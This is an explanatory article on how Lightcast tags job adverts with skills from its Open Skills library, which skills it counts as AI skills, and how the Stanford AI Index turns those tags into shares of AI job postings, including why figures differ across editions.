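# The Lightcast Open Skills taxonomy and its definition of an AI job

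## What is the Open Skills library, and how does a job advert get its skill tags?

The Lightcast Open Skills library is a public list of more than 30,000 skills, from hotel management to deep learning. Lightcast, a labor-market data company, uses it to label job adverts. When the company's software finds one of these skills in the text of an advert, it tags the advert with the skill's name. Lightcast classifies some of these skills as AI skills, and an advert tagged with at least one of them counts as an AI posting. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence, relies on Lightcast's counts and calls these postings "AI jobs". Many economists also rely on the counts.

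They count AI jobs through skills because official codes are little help in identifying them. Statistical agencies sort jobs by occupation and industry, and AI work spans categories in both. The US occupational classification has codes for software developers and data scientists, and a machine-learning engineer could reasonably go under either. Industry codes help even less. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* gives each company one code, for the industry it works in most, so an engineer who trains models for Walmart counts as retail. Lightcast describes official classifications as "often too slow or too broad". It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the criticism seems fair for AI. The advert itself usually names the skills the employer wants, whatever code the job is given.

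### Two companies, two taxonomies

Lightcast grew out of two American firms, Burning Glass Technologies and Emsi. *Data Is in Our DNA* (Taska, 2022) recounts that Burning Glass Technologies started in 1999 with software for parsing résumés, and that new owners used the software on online job adverts after 2002. Two economics professors at the University of Idaho founded Emsi in 2001, and its first product measured what colleges contribute to their local economies. Burning Glass Technologies announced the merger in June 2021, with new funding from the investment firm KKR. The combined company traded as Emsi Burning Glass for a year and took the name Lightcast at the end of June 2022.

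Each firm brought its own list of skills. Lightcast's *History* dates the first Burning Glass taxonomy to 2011 and the launch of Open Skills, which came from Emsi, to 2019. *Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work* (2020), which used about 170 million US adverts from 2010 to 2017, describes the Burning Glass taxonomy as some 17,000 entries in 572 clusters and 28 families. It treats the entries as tasks rather than skills, on the ground that a firm writing an advert knows what work it needs done but has not yet met the worker. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also took its job-posting data from Burning Glass. A paper from 2020 and a paper from 2026 may therefore both refer to "AI skills" and credit what is now the same company, but use lists of different sizes and designs.

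### How the library is arranged

Lightcast defines a skill as any attribute that an employer may use to describe a job's requirements, or that a candidate may use to stand out. This definition is broad enough to include Python, Dementia, Nursing Homes and Mandarin Chinese, all of which are official skill names. Many entries are closer to subjects than to abilities. A tag shows only that the software found the subject in the advert, not how much of the job involves the skill or how good at it the applicant has to be.

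The entries are arranged in three levels. Until October 2026, the top level had 31 categories, broad areas such as Finance or Information Technology. The second level had more than 400 subcategories, each grouping skills that people use together, or in place of one another, for one aspect of a job. The skills themselves form the bottom level. Lightcast gives their number as both 32,000 and 34,000 in the same overview, and its *Universal Standard* gives 35,000, so the exact total is uncertain.

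Each skill belongs to one subcategory, and each subcategory to one category. This keeps the hierarchy simple, but a skill that spans two fields has to go in one of them. As a result, AI skills were scattered over several categories, and nobody could count AI postings by selecting just one. Lightcast gathered the AI skills into a single category only with version 10 of the taxonomy, in October 2026.

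A second sorting, by type, runs across the hierarchy. Lightcast's *Frequently Asked Questions* names three types:

- Specialized skills belong mainly to some occupations or to a specific task. NumPy, a code library for numerical work, is one.
- Common skills turn up across many occupations and industries. Communication is the obvious case, but Microsoft Excel is in this group too.
- Certifications are qualifications that an industry or education body recognizes, such as a cosmetology license.

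Until early 2022 Lightcast called specialized skills "hard" and common skills "soft", and older papers use those words. It also flags software and spoken languages separately, and some researchers use those flags to group skills instead. *An economic geography dataset of U.S. skill specialization, relatedness, and complexity* (2026) sorts the skills in 433.6 million US postings from 2010 to 2024 into specialized, software and common. It counts 29,256 distinct skill names, which gives an idea of how much of the library appears in real adverts.

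### From advert to tags

Before any software looks for skills, Lightcast collects adverts from job boards and company websites. Its current and past sources number more than 220,000 worldwide. For each site, its engineers write a program called a "spider" that visits regularly and copies anything new.

Most of the adverts collected are duplicates, because employers advertise the same job in several places. Lightcast removes duplicates in two steps. Each spider skips adverts it has already collected from its own site. The system then compares job title, company, location and similar fields across sites, and treats matches within 60 days as one posting. Together these steps remove up to 80% of the adverts. An advert that runs for longer than 60 days can still be counted more than once. In Lightcast's example, if Google ran the same advert daily for a year on different sources, it would count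 six times. A further cleaning step removes roughly 1% of the data each month, mostly spam, pyramid schemes and similar adverts.

The number of remaining postings can differ from the number of vacancies, because an employer can advertise one opening twice or hire five people from one advert. Lightcast acknowledges this and describes its data as a measure of recruitment marketing.

The software next tags the skills. It first splits the text into units and strips out punctuation and line breaks, then scans for sequences of words that indicate a skill. Each skill has one official name, but the English-language models also recognize aliases, acronyms, abbreviations and names no longer in use.

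Some terms in job adverts are ambiguous, so the software uses the surrounding words to interpret them. Lightcast's standard example is "AWS", which can mean Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing platform, or the American Welding Society. It almost certainly means the cloud platform next to "microservices" and the welding society next to "inspection of pipe joints".

Finally, Lightcast gives each candidate skill a confidence score and discards those below a threshold. Lightcast's *Endpoint Examples*, part of the documentation for its public extraction service, gives a scale of 0 to 1 and a default threshold of 0.5, which users can change. Lightcast mentions accuracy thresholds for its own postings but doesn't give their values, so someone who runs adverts through the public service cannot be sure of getting the same tags as in the commercial data.

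An invented advert shows the steps at work:

> Analyst, county hospital. You will use Python to build machine learning models that forecast demand for beds, keep our data pipelines running on AWS, and communicate results to ward managers. Free parking.

Say the hospital posts this advert on its own website on March 3 and two job boards copy it within the week. All three adverts have the same title, employer and location, so Lightcast merges them into one posting. The scan finds five candidate skills: "Python", "machine learning", "forecast", "AWS" and "communicate". The mentions of data pipelines and code indicate that "Python" is the programming language, not the snake, and that "AWS" is Amazon Web Services, not a welding term. Suppose "forecast" scores 0.4, because the word is common in ordinary prose, and the rest score above 0.5. "Forecast" is dropped, and the posting gets four tags,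 which are Python (Programming Language), Machine Learning, Amazon Web Services and Communication. That is fewer than the average of 13 skills per posting given in an older version of Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, but real adverts are longer than this example.

A plain keyword search would do worse on this text, because a search for "AWS" would also return adverts for welding inspectors, and a search for "Amazon Web Services" would miss this advert. Lightcast's *When are Job Postings and Profiles Updated?* describes the taggers as machine-learning classifiers that people curate. Lightcast keeps adjusting them, and it changed the tagging model in 2025, which affected the AI Index.

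But the software can only work on the words the employer chose. If the hospital had written "statistical models" instead of "machine learning models", the posting would very likely lose its Machine Learning tag and no longer count as an AI posting, though the analyst's work would be the same. An advert for a receptionist could also get the tag if the hospital mentioned machine learning in the paragraph about itself.

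Outside checks on the tags are scarce. Nesta's *Pipeline summary and metrics*, which documents the British innovation charity's rival skill extractor, includes a small one. The team ran 22 adverts through Lightcast's extractor and judged the results by hand. On average, 12% of the skills were wrong, such as "Flooring" in an advert for a care assistant. Nesta's own tool did worse, at 27% on a sample of 64 adverts. Twenty-two adverts is a very small sample, and the test did not measure how many skills Lightcast's extractor missed. If 12% is roughly right, a posting with 13 tags has one or two wrong ones. Most of these, like "Flooring", will not affect a count of AI jobs, but a posting needs only one tag from the AI skill list to be counted, so a single wrong tag can misclassify it.

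Users can check why a text received a particular tag, at least for text they supply themselves. Lightcast's *Extract skills with source tracing* documents a function that returns each skill with the words that produced the match and the context that supported it.

### Who changes the list, and how often

Lightcast's in-house taxonomists decide what goes into the library. They research new and fading skills and consider requests from customers and suggestions from the public. Lightcast updates the library every four weeks, though some of its pages still give an older two-week schedule. An update can add skills, remove or merge old ones, and change the rules the software uses to recognize them. Lightcast merged nearly 500 skills into others over several years, and then more than 1,000 at once in version 10.

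Every four weeks Lightcast also uses its latest classifiers to retag every raw posting it has ever collected, then removes duplicates and publishes the result. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, the tag appeared on any older advert whose text matched.

Without this retagging of old adverts, every new skill would show up as a sudden jump in demand on the day the taxonomists added it. But retagging also means that figures for past years can change, including the AI share for 2019, which is AI postings as a percentage of all postings that year. Two economists who download the same year's data at different times can therefore get different answers without either having made a mistake. A study is much easier to check if it gives its download date or the version of the taxonomy.

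Lightcast contrasts this pace with that of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and argues that such top-down systems have become hard to keep current. This criticism is somewhat unfair. *Review of skills taxonomies* (2022), which consultants prepared for a British advisory board, notes that O*NET is regularly updated, covers the entire labor market and is open source. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records a thorough reorganization in release 30.3, which has data on 923 occupations and uses job postings as a source for its technology skills.

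For counting AI jobs, the more important difference is that O*NET describes occupations, while Lightcast tags individual adverts. O*NET can show which skills and software data scientists generally use. Lightcast's tags make it possible to separate an accountant's advert that lists machine learning from the thousand that do not, and to count such adverts by month or county. O*NET cannot do this because it has one profile for all those accountants. However, its profiles do not change when employers adopt a fashionable phrase.

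### What "open" means

Lightcast calls the library open source, but it restricts commercial use, which open-source software licenses normally allow. The public can browse every skill, read the changelog, and paste an advert or a résumé into a free tool that extracts its skills. The July 2025 version of Lightcast's *Open Terms of Use* lets people copy, share and adapt the list for non-commercial purposes if they credit the company. Commercial use needs a written contract, which Lightcast may refuse.

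Lightcast has restricted access to its API, which lets computer programs use the library. Under the earlier terms, set out in *Free API Access*, anyone could register with an email address. Lightcast's *Access Options to Skills* now limits free access to nonprofits and public-good projects that the company approves, with up to 50 skill extractions a month. Everyone else needs a commercial license.

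Lightcast sells the tagged adverts as a separate product. The Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on immigration, signed a one-year contract for vacancy data in July 2025 at £13,500 before tax, according to Find a Tender (2025), the government's procurement site. At the University of Illinois, only the business school's faculty and researchers may use its subscription, and only for scholarly work, according to Data Science Research Services' *Lightcast*. Without a subscription, a reader can look up any skill in the library and test the extractor on a sample advert, but cannot recount the AI postings behind a published figure.

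## Which skills count as AI skills, and how has the list changed?

The hospital advert in the earlier example has four skill tags, and only Machine Learning makes it an AI posting. Python does not count as an AI skill, although most people who build machine learning models write in it. Lightcast determines which skills count by selecting a separate list of AI skills from the library.

This AI skill list is separate from the library's own hierarchy, which files each skill in a single category, roughly by industry. The list cuts across those categories. It groups LiDAR, the laser sensing that helps self-driving cars measure distances, with chatbots and decision trees because Lightcast's researchers treat all three as signs of AI work. Lightcast built the list through its work on the Stanford AI Index and offers it to subscribers as one of its "Lightcast Sectors", ready-made filters for parts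 of the labor market that official codes miss. Other sectors cover green jobs and the cannabis industry.

Lightcast uses the name "Artificial Intelligence" for three things: a single skill in the library, a cluster on the AI skill list that includes this skill, and the sector that covers the whole list. When Lightcast's *Quantifying AI* describes artificial intelligence overtaking machine learning in US job adverts, it compares two clusters. The sector was always ahead of machine learning because it includes the machine learning cluster.

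### The list in 2024

O’Kane, in *Using Online Labor Market Data to Measure AI Impact*, a 2024 paper for Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, printed a version of the list in full. Layla O'Kane was Lightcast's director of research at the time. Her version has 224 skills in eight clusters:

| Skill cluster | Number of skills | Typical entries |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning | 78 | Random Forest Algorithm, Reinforcement Learning, PyTorch |
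| Natural Language Processing | 46 | Chatbot, Machine Translation, Sentiment Analysis |
| Artificial Intelligence | 32 | Artificial Intelligence, Expert Systems, Ethical AI |
| Visual Image Recognition | 20 | Computer Vision, Facial Recognition, Image Segmentation |
| Neural Networks | 18 | Deep Learning, Convolutional Neural Networks, TensorFlow |
| Robotics | 13 | Robotic Programming, Motion Planning, Servomotor |
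| Autonomous Driving | 11 | Autonomous Vehicles, LiDAR, Unmanned Aerial Systems |
| Generative Artificial Intelligence | 6 | ChatGPT, Prompt Engineering, Large Language Modeling |

Some entries are whole fields, such as computer vision. Others are particular methods, software libraries like PyTorch, or products like Cortana, Microsoft's former voice assistant. The list has no general programming languages. O'Kane mentions Python as the kind of technical skill that a definition of AI could include, but it isn't on her list, which seems sensible given how many programmers use Python for work unrelated to AI. A few entries, such as Interactive Kiosk and Sorting Algorithm, have no obvious connection with AI.

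Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images or other content, was the smallest cluster by far. Its six entries were ChatGPT, generative adversarial networks, generative artificial intelligence, large language modeling, prompt engineering and variational autoencoders. The adversarial networks and autoencoders are technical methods that predate ChatGPT by most of a decade. ChatGPT was the only chatbot in the cluster, so an advert that asked for experience with Claude or Gemini but named no skill on the list would not have counted as an AI posting.

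The boundaries between clusters are somewhat arbitrary. "Large Language Modeling" is under generative AI, but "Language Model" is under natural language processing, and the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, is under machine learning. OpenCV, a software library for computer vision, is under autonomous driving. These placements don't change the total number of AI postings, since any one of the 224 tags is enough for a posting to count, but they do affect comparisons between clusters. In the 2024 version, a posting that asked for knowledge of transformers counted toward machine learning for that skill, not generative AI.

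### Why Lightcast uses a basket of skills

O'Kane calls the method a "basket of skills", and her main argument for it is that AI work turns up in too many occupations and industries. Lightcast's Hatton and Lowney later found, in *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*, that AI occupations accounted for 0.3% of job postings in the first quarter of 2026 and only 7% of what they call AI adoption. The other 93% came from existing occupations whose adverts now include AI skills, so a search for job titles such as "prompt engineer" would miss nearly all of it.

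A second reason is that the basket covers people who use AI as well as people who build it. O'Kane gives the example of a software engineer who builds a machine learning model and a curriculum writer who uses ChatGPT for copyediting. Both adverts would count. She also presents the method as a way to tell the two groups apart, but the list alone is not always enough, because the same tag can appear on both kinds of advert. A copywriter may draft text with ChatGPT, while a developer may connect it to a company's customer database. A researcher has to look at the occupation or the other skills in the advert to separate them. Hatton and Lowney did this for jobs involving AI agents. They found that six of the top ten occupations were technical, and concluded that these workers mostly build agents rather than use them.

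The 2024 list is also weighted heavily toward people who build AI. Few people who only use AI at work will see "Hyperparameter Optimization" or "Support Vector Machine" in an advert for their job. The main entries that could capture everyday use are ChatGPT, Prompt Engineering, AI Copywriting and the term "artificial intelligence". Although the list covers both groups in principle, a count based on this version would have detected a new team of machine learning engineers much more reliably than an office where everyone had started using a chatbot.

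The third reason is flexibility, since researchers can add a skill when a new technology appears, look at one cluster alone, or ask which other skills employers want alongside AI. O'Kane offers her list as "a working definition" and accepts that the version in Lightcast's own software may not suit every purpose. She also points out that flexibility doesn't remove delays in the data. If a government funds generative AI in school curricula, the effect may not appear until employers start asking for the skill by name.

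The approach is older than O'Kane's paper. Lightcast credits the economist Daron Acemoglu with helping to pioneer it in a 2019 paper.

### From 224 skills to more than 400

Lightcast refreshes the library monthly, but it updates the AI skill list less often. Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026), which republishes the AI Index figures, describes a yearly update. Lightcast's *Analyst Platform Changelog*, which covers the company's subscription software, lists updates to the AI sector on July 7, 2025 and February 16, 2026. Lightcast worked on the second update with the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which publishes the AI Index. Lightcast can therefore tag adverts with a skill added to the library in spring for months before it uses that skill to identify AI postings.

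Lightcast's own pages disagree about how long the list has become:

- Magrini (2025), in *Can Job Postings Data Track AI Demand?*, counts over 350 skills in nine clusters. Elena Magrini, who leads Lightcast's global research, published the article in June 2025 and revised it in March 2026, so the figure could belong to either date.
- Magrini, in *Emerging skills in AI jobs*, gives more than 400 skills in ten clusters. The article has no date, but it uses data up to April 2026.
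- Lightcast's *How Can We Understand AI?* gives over 300 skills in ten "sectors", apparently another word for clusters. This page also has no date, and it was still online in November 2026.

The first two figures are consistent with one list growing over time. The third combines the newer number of groups with the smallest number of skills, and may be an old figure that nobody updated. "Over 300" is also true of a list of 400. If the 2024 version and the list of more than 400 are comparable, the list grew by nearly 80% in about two years. That comparison is a little uncertain, because O'Kane presented her list as an example of the skills a definition could include.

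The number of clusters probably went from eight to ten through the addition of AI ethics and then AI agents. The 2024 list had one entry plainly about ethics, Ethical AI, and a closely related one, Explainable AI, both in the general Artificial Intelligence cluster. O'Kane wanted more focus on ethics in measurement. She cited work in which Lightcast and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, searched AI postings in 14 countries for phrases such as "responsible AI" and "AI ethics". Fewer than 2% of AI postings in each country contained them, and only 0.5% did in the United States. By early March 2026, Our World in Data listed AI ethics and governance as a separate group, alongside machine learning and generative AI.

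The ethics and governance skills widen the definition in a different direction from the other groups. Before they were added, an AI posting nearly always mentioned a technology, a technique or a product. Now an advert for a compliance officer who checks that a bank's systems follow the rules on AI can count, even if the job involves no technical work. Policymakers may well want to know about such jobs, but most people would be less likely to call them AI jobs.

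AI agents got their own cluster for the 2026 AI Index. Hatton and Lowney define agentic AI as software that takes actions on its own instead of only answering questions, and they count more than 86,000 postings that mentioned agentic AI skills in 2025. Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* gives "AI agents" and "agentic systems" as examples from the cluster. The 2024 list already included Multi-Agent Systems and Intelligent Agent, both older computer science terms.

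A new cluster may add fewer postings to the AI total than the number that mention its skills, because some of those postings were already counted. For example, a posting that asks for experience with agentic systems and machine learning already qualified because of machine learning. Only postings that mention agents and no other listed skill increase the total. Moving an existing skill into a new cluster adds no postings.

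Lightcast's description of the AI sector has not kept up with these changes. Lightcast dates the latest update February 16, 2026, but the description still names only seven areas, which are the eight clusters of 2024 without generative AI. It does not list agents or ethics.

### A category for AI in version 10.1

On October 23, 2026, Lightcast changed the library's hierarchy in version 10.1 of the taxonomy, moving AI skills from several categories into a new one, "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". Its subcategories include Applied Generative AI and AI Copilots and Chatbots. Lightcast wants the category to cover all skills related to AI adoption, and its taxonomists can add new AI skills to it.

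The category can also be used on more data than the AI sector, which covers only US adverts. Subscribers can apply the category to adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and the global data, and to workers' online profiles. Lightcast added a separate "2026 Global AI Skills" group for its global data in March 2026.

The same update merged over 1,000 skills across the whole library to remove overlaps. Restaurant Management, for example, became part of Restaurant Operation. Lightcast says that every advert with the old tag now has the merged one, and that it has updated its customers' saved groups of skills to match. The merger still loses some information, although Lightcast says it loses none. A customer whose group contained only Restaurant Management will now also get adverts that mentioned only Restaurant Operation, and can no longer tell the two apart.

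Merging skills could also affect the AI skill list. The 2024 version had several near-duplicates, such as Deep Learning and Deep Learning Methods. If Lightcast merges two listed skills like these, the list gets shorter but covers the same adverts. If it merges a listed skill into a broader one that was not on the list, the definition of an AI job widens without anyone having decided that it should. Lightcast's public changelog records each merger, so a researcher with a copy of the list can check for such cases.

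There is no sign that the new category replaces the AI skill list. Lightcast mentioned neither the AI sector nor the AI Index when it announced the category, and in November 2026 it still used the list to define an AI job. Our World in Data expects the next yearly figures in April 2027, which would be the first since the change.

Until then, it is safest to treat the category and the list as two different definitions. An advert whose only relevant tag is Servomotor counted as an AI posting under the 2024 list, but it would count under the new category only if Lightcast had filed servomotors under AI rather than, say, engineering.

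## How does the Stanford AI Index turn the list into a share of AI jobs?

Stanford HAI's AI Index collects statistics on AI research, investment, policy and public opinion. Its chapter on the economy includes Lightcast's figures for job adverts, and the main one is the AI share:

AI share = (postings with at least one AI skill tag ÷ all postings) × 100

An advert counts once, however many AI skills it has. The hospital advert, with its single Machine Learning tag, adds one to the numerator, and so does an advert for a research engineer with fifteen AI tags. The denominator is the number of online adverts Lightcast collected for that country and year, excluding duplicates. Lightcast estimates that its US adverts capture over 99% of labor demand, based on a comparison with the government's survey of job openings. It says the missing jobs are mostly in small businesses and union hiring halls.

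Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the US AI share for 2025 at 2.56%. The counts for the states and Washington, DC, add up to 994,372 AI postings, so the denominator must be about 39 million. Of the countries and territories in the report, Singapore has the highest share, at 4.69%, followed by Hong Kong (3.48%), Luxembourg (3.43%) and Spain (3.31%). The United Kingdom is at 1.93%, and Croatia is last at 0.38%.

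The AI share varies widely across US industries. In the information sector, which includes software publishers and telecom companies, it was 13.2% in 2025, up from 7.8% in 2024. Professional, scientific and technical services had the second-highest share at 6.5%, followed by finance and insurance at 5.3%. The share was under 0.5% in waste management and administrative support.

The AI Index gives two percentages for each state that are easy to confuse. California had 170,881 AI postings, which was 17.2% of all AI postings in the country, but AI postings made up 4.3% of all job postings in California. Washington, DC, had 1.4% of the country's AI postings, but they made up 6.2% of its own job postings, a higher share than in any state.

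### Why the clusters add up to more than the total

Stanford HAI also breaks the US figure down by skill cluster. The middle column below shows its 2025 percentages, and the last column shows each one divided by 2.56%.

| Skill cluster | Share of all US postings | Share of US AI postings |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1.70% | 66% |
| Machine learning | 0.99% | 39% |
| Generative AI | 0.41% | 16% |
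| AI agents | 0.23% | 9% |
| Natural language processing | 0.22% | 9% |
| Neural networks | 0.20% | 8% |
| Autonomous driving | 0.14% | 5% |
| Visual image recognition | 0.09% | 4% |
| Robotics | 0.08% | 3% |
| AI ethics, governance and regulations | 0.05% | 2% |
| Sum | 4.11% | 161% |

The sum is well above 2.56% because one advert can fall in several clusters. If the hospital had also asked for prompt engineering, its advert would count in both machine learning and generative AI, but still only once in the national total. An AI advert falls in 1.6 clusters on average, so adding up the clusters to count all AI jobs would overstate the total by 60%.

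The two largest clusters already add up to 2.69%, so some adverts must be in both. The published figures don't give enough information to work out how many are in both, or how many adverts count only because of one cluster. The second number would show how much of the AI share depends on any one part of the list.

### How common are ethics and governance skills?

The ethics and governance cluster appears in roughly 20,000 postings, which is 0.05% of all US postings and about 2% of AI postings. Because the 0.05% figure is rounded, the true share of AI postings could be anywhere from 1.8% to 2.1%.

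This is much higher than the 0.5% that O'Kane (2024) cites for the United States, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.5% comes from *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, a Lightcast and OECD study by Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues, which searched adverts from 2019 to 2022 for phrases about ethics. The AI Index counts tags for eight skills, which include AI Security and AI Literacy as well as Ethical AI. An advert for a security engineer or a teacher could match one of these without mentioning ethics.

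The cluster has also gained skills. Kariuki (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, lists only four and puts the cluster's share at 0.02% of all US postings in 2024, or about 1% of AI postings. The 2026 edition adds AI Safety, AI Literacy, Human AI Interaction and AI Alignment. The cluster's share of AI postings roughly doubled between editions, while its number of skills also doubled. Some of the increase in share may well be real, but these figures cannot show how much.

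### A share of what?

The 2026 edition mistakenly presents two figures for a single skill, "Generative Artificial Intelligence", as figures for generative AI skills as a group. Stanford HAI writes that mentions of generative AI skills grew by 111% from 2024 to 2025, but that their share of all AI postings fell by 5%. The 5% comes from a chart in which the single skill drops from 66.08% to 62.62%. The chart's title describes these percentages as shares of generative AI skills in AI job postings.

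These percentages cannot be shares of AI postings. If 62.62% of the 994,372 AI postings had mentioned generative AI, there would be more than 620,000 such postings, but the adjacent chart shows 138,188.

The denominator is almost certainly the total number of generative AI skill mentions. The chart has ten skills, and their percentages for 2025 add up to 99%. There would be no reason to expect a total so close to 100% if these were shares of postings, since one posting can mention several of the skills and most AI postings mention none. Dividing 138,188 by 62.62% gives a denominator of about 220,700. The counts for the ten skills add up to 218,599, which is 99% of that. The missing 1% would be the other ten skills in the cluster, which are too rare to appear in the chart.

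The skill appears in 138,188 of the 994,372 AI postings, or about 14%. The whole generative AI cluster appears in about 16%, as in the table above.

The direction is wrong too. The number of adverts with this skill rose by 111%, so its share of AI postings could have fallen by 5% only if the number of AI postings had grown by about 122%. Lightcast reports that the AI share of US adverts grew by 55%, so the total number of US adverts would also have had to grow by more than 40% in a year, which is very unlikely. Kariuki's figures for 2024 imply about 658,000 AI postings, of which 66,635, or 10%, had the skill. The share therefore probably rose from around 10% to 14%. The skill's share of generative AI mentions fell instead, because employers' demand for more specific skills grew faster. For example, adverts that mention prompt engineering rose by 261%.

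The same denominator problem affects Stanford HAI's conclusion that demand is moving from chat tools toward agents. Stanford HAI takes as a sign of this that the share of AI postings mentioning ChatGPT, chatbots or conversational AI declined, and its chart shows a 35% drop for ChatGPT. But the number of adverts that mention ChatGPT rose 160%, from 5,535 to 14,376, much faster than AI postings grew. ChatGPT declined only relative to the other skills in the AI agents cluster. The conclusion is still partly right, since adverts mentioning "Agentic AI" rose from 151 to 16,541. Employers seem to have asked for both more often, with a much larger increase for agents.

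### Why figures from different editions don't fit together

Readers can't build a longer series by combining the latest figure from each edition.

The list changes every year, and Stanford HAI counts 24 skills added for the 2026 edition. Lightcast also moves existing skills between clusters. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot were in the generative AI cluster in the 2025 edition and are in AI agents in the 2026 edition. In the chart with the wrong denominator, the 2024 bar for "Generative Artificial Intelligence" rose from 60.48% in the 2025 edition to 66.08% in the 2026 edition, although the number of adverts fell slightly. The bar probably rose because moving ChatGPT and Copilot left fewer mentions to divide by.

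Lightcast also changes the job advert data used to calculate the share. On November 22, 2025, it introduced a new model for tagging skills in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Dutch, and told users to expect shifts in the tags. On January 16, 2026, it added adverts from large national sources. It estimates that this raised the number of new adverts for 2025 by 40% in Belgium, 30% in the Netherlands and 20% in Germany and Spain. Extra adverts can lower the AI share even if demand for AI skills stays the same. For example, if none of the added Dutch adverts mentioned AI, a share of 1.25% would fall to 0.96%.

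Several editions have figures for the same year, so it is possible to see how large the revisions are:

| US figure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share, 2022 | 2.0% | – | about 1.5% |
| AI share, 2023 | 1.6% | 1.4% | – |
| AI share, 2024 | – | 1.79% | about 1.65% |
| AI share in the information sector, 2024 | – | 9.33% | 7.82% |
| Adverts with Generative Artificial Intelligence, 2023 | 15,410 | 15,741 | – |
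| Adverts with Generative Artificial Intelligence, 2024 | – | 66,635 | 65,557 |
| Adverts with Large Language Modeling, 2024 | – | 19,562 | 19,045 |
| Adverts with Prompt Engineering, 2024 | – | 6,263 | 6,152 |

The shares for the 2024 edition come from Stanford HAI's summary of it, and the advert count comes from Lightcast's *The Stanford AI Index Report*. The two approximate shares in the last column are calculated from Lightcast's statement that the 2025 share was 55% higher than in 2024 and 72% higher than in 2022. Dividing the 2025 share of 2.56% by 1.55 and 1.72 gives 1.65% and 1.49%. Lightcast also rounds the 2025 share to 2.5% in the same article, which would make both results slightly lower. The 2026 edition plots a line for the United States that includes 2023, but it prints only the value for 2025.

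The three counts for individual skills in 2024 are only 1.6% to 2.6% lower in the newer edition, while the AI share for 2024 is about 8% lower and the share for the information sector is 16% lower. The AI share for 2022 fell by about a quarter, but over two new editions rather than one.

The longer list cannot have caused these drops in the figures for past years, because adding skills can only increase the number of adverts counted as AI postings. Unless Lightcast also removed some important skills, the cause must be a change in the tagging or in the total number of adverts. Tagging is more likely, because Lightcast's notice about new sources does not list the United States among the countries affected. Neither Lightcast nor Stanford HAI explains the drops in the US figures.

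Combining figures from different editions can reverse a trend. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) gives a US average of 1.9% for 2022. The next two editions give 1.6% for 2023 and 1.8% for 2024, and the 2026 edition gives 2.6% for 2025. In this combined series, demand for AI skills was lower in 2024 than in 2022, but within the 2026 edition it was higher, at about 1.65% compared with 1.5%. The combined series also understates growth from 2024 to 2025. It shows an increase of 43%, from 1.79% to 2.56%, while Lightcast's own comparison gives 55%. The gap is wider for the information sector, with growth of 42% across editions and 69% within the 2026 edition.

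The comparison is even less reliable for countries where Lightcast changed the language model. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, the latest figure rose from 1.24% to 3.31% for Spain and from 0.65% to 2.41% for Chile, but fell from 1.25% to 1.04% for the Netherlands, from 1.10% to 0.99% for France and from 1.06% to 0.84% for Austria. It seems unlikely that demand for AI skills nearly tripled in Spain while falling in France. The new tagging model and the new sources seem likely to have caused at least part of these changes. The model can't explain all of them, because Sweden's figure also doubled, from 1.31% to 2.77%, and Swedish was not one of the five languages.

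### Do the trends stay consistent?

Lightcast assures users in its notice that "year-over-year trend lines remain consistent with previous analyses" even if total volumes change. It says this under the heading for new sources and locations, and gives no such assurance about the new tagging model. Stanford HAI gives the assurance more broadly, in a footnote to its section on AI demand across countries, and links to Lightcast's notice.

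The assurance holds up well for individual skills. In the 2025 edition, adverts for "Generative Artificial Intelligence" grew by 323% from 2023 to 2024. With the revised count for 2024, the growth would be 316%, which is essentially the same trend.

The evidence for the AI share is weaker. A revision preserves a trend if it changes every year's figure by about the same proportion, but this one reduced the 2022 figure far more than the 2024 figure. The 2024 edition's main finding about jobs was that the share fell from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, which Stanford HAI attributed to fewer adverts from leading AI firms and a smaller proportion of tech roles in those companies. Lightcast published an article about the fall, *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?* (2024). If the 2022 figure is now about 1.5%, the fall must have been smaller than first reported, unless the 2023 figure has dropped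 just as far. The share may still have fallen, but checking this requires the 2026 edition's figure for 2023.

That value is in the data behind the chart. Our World in Data uses the whole 2014 to 2025 series from the 2026 edition, and replaces the older figures when a new edition comes out. Anyone comparing years should do the same and expect the 2025 figure to change in April 2027.

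## How much does measured demand depend on the definition?

A different definition can change the AI share even more than the revisions between editions of the AI Index do. Borgonovi and colleagues also used Lightcast's adverts in their OECD study but applied a stricter rule. Their article on VoxEU, a website for economic research, gives a US share of 0.84% for 2022, roughly half the AI Index's figure.

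### When one skill is enough

Lightcast's one-skill rule works well only if every entry on the AI skill list is a good sign of AI work by itself. Several entries on the 2024 list that O’Kane printed are not:

- Apache Spark is software for processing large amounts of data on many computers at once. Developers often use it for machine learning, but a data engineer can also use it to merge a supermarket's sales records.
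- A servomotor is a motor that a controller can move to an exact position. Robots have them, and so do packaging machines.
- A screen reader reads web pages aloud for blind people. A web developer may need to test a site with one.
- Remote sensing means measuring the Earth's surface from a distance, usually from aircraft or satellites. Foresters use it to map trees.
- An interactive kiosk is a self-service terminal, like the touchscreens that take orders in fast-food restaurants.

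These false positives come from the list of AI skills, so better tagging would not prevent them. When a packaging company asks for experience with servomotors, the tag can be accurate because the company does want that skill, but the list treats it as an AI skill.

Figures in Lightcast's *Beyond The Buzz* (2025) suggest that the definition matters a lot in some kinds of work. Among AI postings in maintenance, repair and installation, 38% mention autonomous driving skills and 24% mention robotics skills. The percentages for all the other skill clusters add up to only 44%, so more than half of these postings must count as AI postings solely because of autonomous driving or robotics. Many are probably for people who repair sensors or industrial machines, though some of that equipment may well contain AI.

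The effect on the national total is smaller, since the same two clusters appeared in less than 9% of US AI postings in 2025. Spark could matter more because it belongs to the much larger machine learning cluster. Lightcast does not publish the number of postings that count as AI jobs only because they mention Spark.

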